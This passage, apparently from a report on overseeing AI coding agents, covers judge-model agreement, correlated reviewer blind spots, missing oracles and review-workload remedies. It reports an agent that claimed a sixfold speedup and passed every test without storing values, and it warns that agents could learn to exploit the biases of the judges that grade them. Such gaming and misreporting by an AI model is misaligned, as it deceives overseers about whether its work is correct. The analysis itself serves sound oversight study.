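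Other tests have found much closer agreement. In SREGym and the AIDev study of follow-up fixes, people confirmed at least 90% of the judge verdicts they checked. But SREGym used planted faults with known right answers, and the AIDev judge could compare a change with its later repair, neither of which is possible when judging a new change.

High agreement can also hide poor detection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which two graders agree on 90 of 100 items. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and split on the other 10, with each grader passing five that the other fails. If one grader is an expert who is always right, the other has caught only half of the 10 faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

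κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each grader passes 90% of items, so they would agree by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The shop should first find out what share of the known faults a judge catches.

Shen and colleagues summarise several known biases in judges, which tend to favour longer answers and their own output. When judges compare two answers, the order can affect the choice. Repeated runs may disagree, and a small change in the prompt can reverse a verdict. In one cited study, a judge's average accuracy was only 55.4% on security patches designed to deceive. An agent that learns from a judge's verdicts could start writing changes that exploit these biases.

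### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Adding a second checker to make up for a weak one helps less when both tend to miss the same faults. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and if the second checker misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through.

The number of faults that two checkers both miss depends on more than how accurate each one is. Suppose a team plants 1,000 faults and each checker misses 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 10 of the same faults, but if the same kinds of fault mislead both, they might share 50. The team can't work out this overlap from each checker's accuracy, so it has to count the faults that both missed.

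The table shows the effect of adding checkers that each miss 10% of faults on their own. In the last column, half of those misses are faults that no checker could recognise from the material it receives.

| Checkers | Faults missed if misses are independent | If each added checker misses half of what remains | If half of each checker's misses are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
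| 2 | 1% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Judges are likely to share blind spots if they use the same model, training data, prompt or tests. The LeadDev survey suggests that such overlap is common, since 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The practical effect is uncertain. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers agents' pull requests reviewed by other AI tools, but its data do not identify the underlying models or the true defects. The paper proposes planting known faults and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the coding agent, a related model and an independent one.

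*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports very small experiments in which AI reviewers checked five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. In one set, the code looked reasonable but broke a convention of its field. For example, an aircraft maintenance function triggered an inspection only when the aircraft had exceeded limits on both flight hours and flight cycles, although exceeding either limit should have been enough. A panel of four models from three families detected between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A different model can therefore help, but the whole panel may miss some faults unless somebody writes down the convention.

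### The missing oracle

More fundamentally, many changes have no oracle, a procedure that can determine whether a result is correct. The request that led to the shop's stored delivery prices was only for a faster checkout page. It didn't specify how old a price could be, or what customers should see if the carrier's server was down. A test can measure the page's speed, but it can't check the other behaviour because nobody has specified what is correct.

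Even experts working with a screened benchmark disagreed about what was correct. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels and changed 11 of them. In seven cases, the stronger test had required a detail of the official fix that the request did not specify, such as the wording of a message. For 32 of the 55 patches still labelled wrong, the request may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of incomplete requests.

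Partial oracles can help. If a change is meant to improve only the speed, the old version can supply the expected prices. Other checks work without knowing the exact price. For example, two identical baskets sent to the same address should cost the same. These checks can find a wrong result, but passing them doesn't show that the result is what the shop wanted.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, build a general argument from this problem. They distinguish two gaps that remain even if a test or a formal proof is perfect:

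- The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down.
- The model gap is the difference between the conditions that the tests assume and the real world.

The main example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it later. The agent reported about six times the original speed and passed every test, but its program did not store the values. The benchmark generated them from a predictable formula, so the program saved only the starting number and recalculated them. The written requirements did not say that the store must keep whatever value a customer supplies (a requirement gap), and the benchmark used predictable values, which real customers do not send (a model gap).

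Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see a program do something else, and nobody can list every relevant situation in advance. A more detailed model of the world may still omit something, and the world can change after the test. Narrow, fixed tasks are exceptions. An 8-bit adder, which adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a team can define and check the correct output for all of them, though those checks don't cover how much power the adder uses.

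They conclude that adding AI reviewers cannot close the gaps, because reviewers that read the same requirements and tests start from the same premises. Narrowing the gaps further requires outside evidence, either from people with the authority to decide what the software should do or from how it behaves in production.

This position paper reports no experiment, and its premises support some of its conclusions better than others. Its claim that nobody can certify the gaps as closed is convincing, but the same is true of software written by people, which companies release every day. The shop needs failures to be rare and repairable, so the size of the gaps matters more than whether they are fully closed. The paper gives striking examples of the gaps but doesn't estimate how often they cause failures.

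The argument about reviewers is partly right. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the same model, given the same material, caught more wrong patches with more effort. Krentsel and colleagues accept that extra scrutiny can catch ordinary defects. But reviewers may also have information that the shared documents omit. Some models in the maintenance experiment recognised an unstated convention, presumably from their training. A reviewer with different knowledge can therefore narrow the requirement gap a little, although a model is unlikely to have learned one organisation's unwritten rules.

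The title also needs a qualification, which the paper includes. Running a change in production can show that it is wrong but cannot prove that it is right. Someone still has to judge whether the outcome is acceptable, as with the preselected delivery option that raised income.

### Ways to reduce the work

The shop can reduce the burden on reviewers in several ways, each with a drawback. The table assumes 400 changes a day and 15 minutes for an ordinary review.

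| Remedy | Reviewer time per day | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review only the riskier half | 50 hours | Human review of faults in changes rated as safe |
| Review a random 5% | 5 hours | The chance to stop most faults |
| Split every change in two | 133 hours, if each review includes 5 minutes of preparation | 33 more hours, and a view of the whole change |
| Add stronger automatic checks | Depends on how many changes fail | Time to write the checks, and some sound changes |
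| Limit the agents to 256 changes | 64 hours | 144 changes a day |

**Checking by risk** makes the best use of reviewers' time if the team can tell which changes are risky. In the Meta data described earlier, the riskier half of changes caused 84.6% of serious incidents. Reviewers would not catch all of those faults, but they would be checking the changes most likely to contain them. The team can also use simple rules that don't require a prediction, such as reviewing every change to payments, permissions or database structure, because mistakes there are expensive or hard to undo.

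How well a system identifies its own doubtful cases can matter more than its average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed 29.6%. At the shop's volume, that difference would mean nearly ten more hours of review a day.

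Risk-based checking also leaves reviewers with only the rare, difficult cases. Krentsel and colleagues warn that people who work this way lose the routine practice they need to handle those cases.

**Random sampling** measures how often the agents are wrong, including on changes rated as safe, but it does little to protect customers. If 20 of the 400 changes are faulty, a 5% sample includes one of them on average. At that rate, the 300-decision audit described earlier would take the shop 15 days. Sampling may also keep reviewers in practice. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes regularly sending people some cases that the software would normally handle alone, but presents this as an untested design.

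Smaller changes are easier to understand and roll back, and their failures are easier to trace. They can also shorten the queue, because one very long review holds up everything behind it. If every review took the same time, the average wait in the simple queue would be half as long at the same utilisation. But splitting a change adds work, because someone has to find out what each part is for before reading it. It can also hide a fault that appears only when the parts are combined, like the earlier one with products that had no weight.

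**Stronger automatic checks** can save the most time because they run on every change once somebody has written them. Shen and colleagues found that strengthened tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the original benchmark. But some checks will be wrong or too strict. Of the 60 patches that the researchers first labelled wrong, they later relabelled eight as correct because the test required an unstated detail or was broken. With such a test, either the agent wastes time matching an irrelevant detail or a person has to correct the test.

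**Slowing the agents** sacrifices less than it seems to, because unreviewed changes don't help customers. Suppose reviewers have 80 hours a day, enough for 320 changes. If the agents produce 400 a day, the backlog grows by 80 changes a day and reaches 1,600 after 20 working days. By then, many of the changes may conflict with newer code. Limiting the agents to 256 changes a day would keep reviewers busy 80% of the time and the queue short. The shop could do this automatically by letting an agent start a new task only when fewer than a set number of its changes are waiting for review.

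### What money can buy

Organisations can buy test servers, model judges and more realistic test environments, and many could afford to spend more on review than they do. CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026) reports a survey of 450 European IT leaders by a company that sells delivery tools. In the survey, 83% included AI licences in their budgets, but only 38% included developers' review time. For 34%, each hour saved in writing code led to at least an hour of reviewing, testing or fixing it. The shortage of reviewers may therefore be partly due to budgets that leave out review time.

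Hiring more reviewers helps slowly, because a new developer at a shop may know the programming language but not why the warehouse needs addresses in a particular format. Reviewing code used to be one way to learn such things, but 62% of the developers surveyed in *Level Up!* agreed that it offered less opportunity for mentorship than before. A company that gives most reviews to models may save money now but in a few years have fewer people who can judge difficult changes.

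Other limits depend on customers and time. A small shop cannot easily buy the traffic that a canary release needs, and a fault that takes thirty days to appear can't be found in one day, whatever the budget. Releasing changes separately makes failures easier to trace but slows delivery. Finding out how held-back releases would have turned out requires releasing them to some customers. A company can compensate a customer whose private information was emailed to someone else, but the recipient will still have seen it.

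Hiring more reviewers also cannot settle a question that the shop has not decided. Ten more reviewers could not determine how old a stored delivery price may be, because that depends on how much undercharging the owner will accept in return for a faster page. Once the owner decides that no price may be more than an hour old, the pipeline can check every later change against that rule with almost no extra work. The owner then needs to consider only changes that raise a new question, but an agent that writes 400 changes a day can raise many of them.
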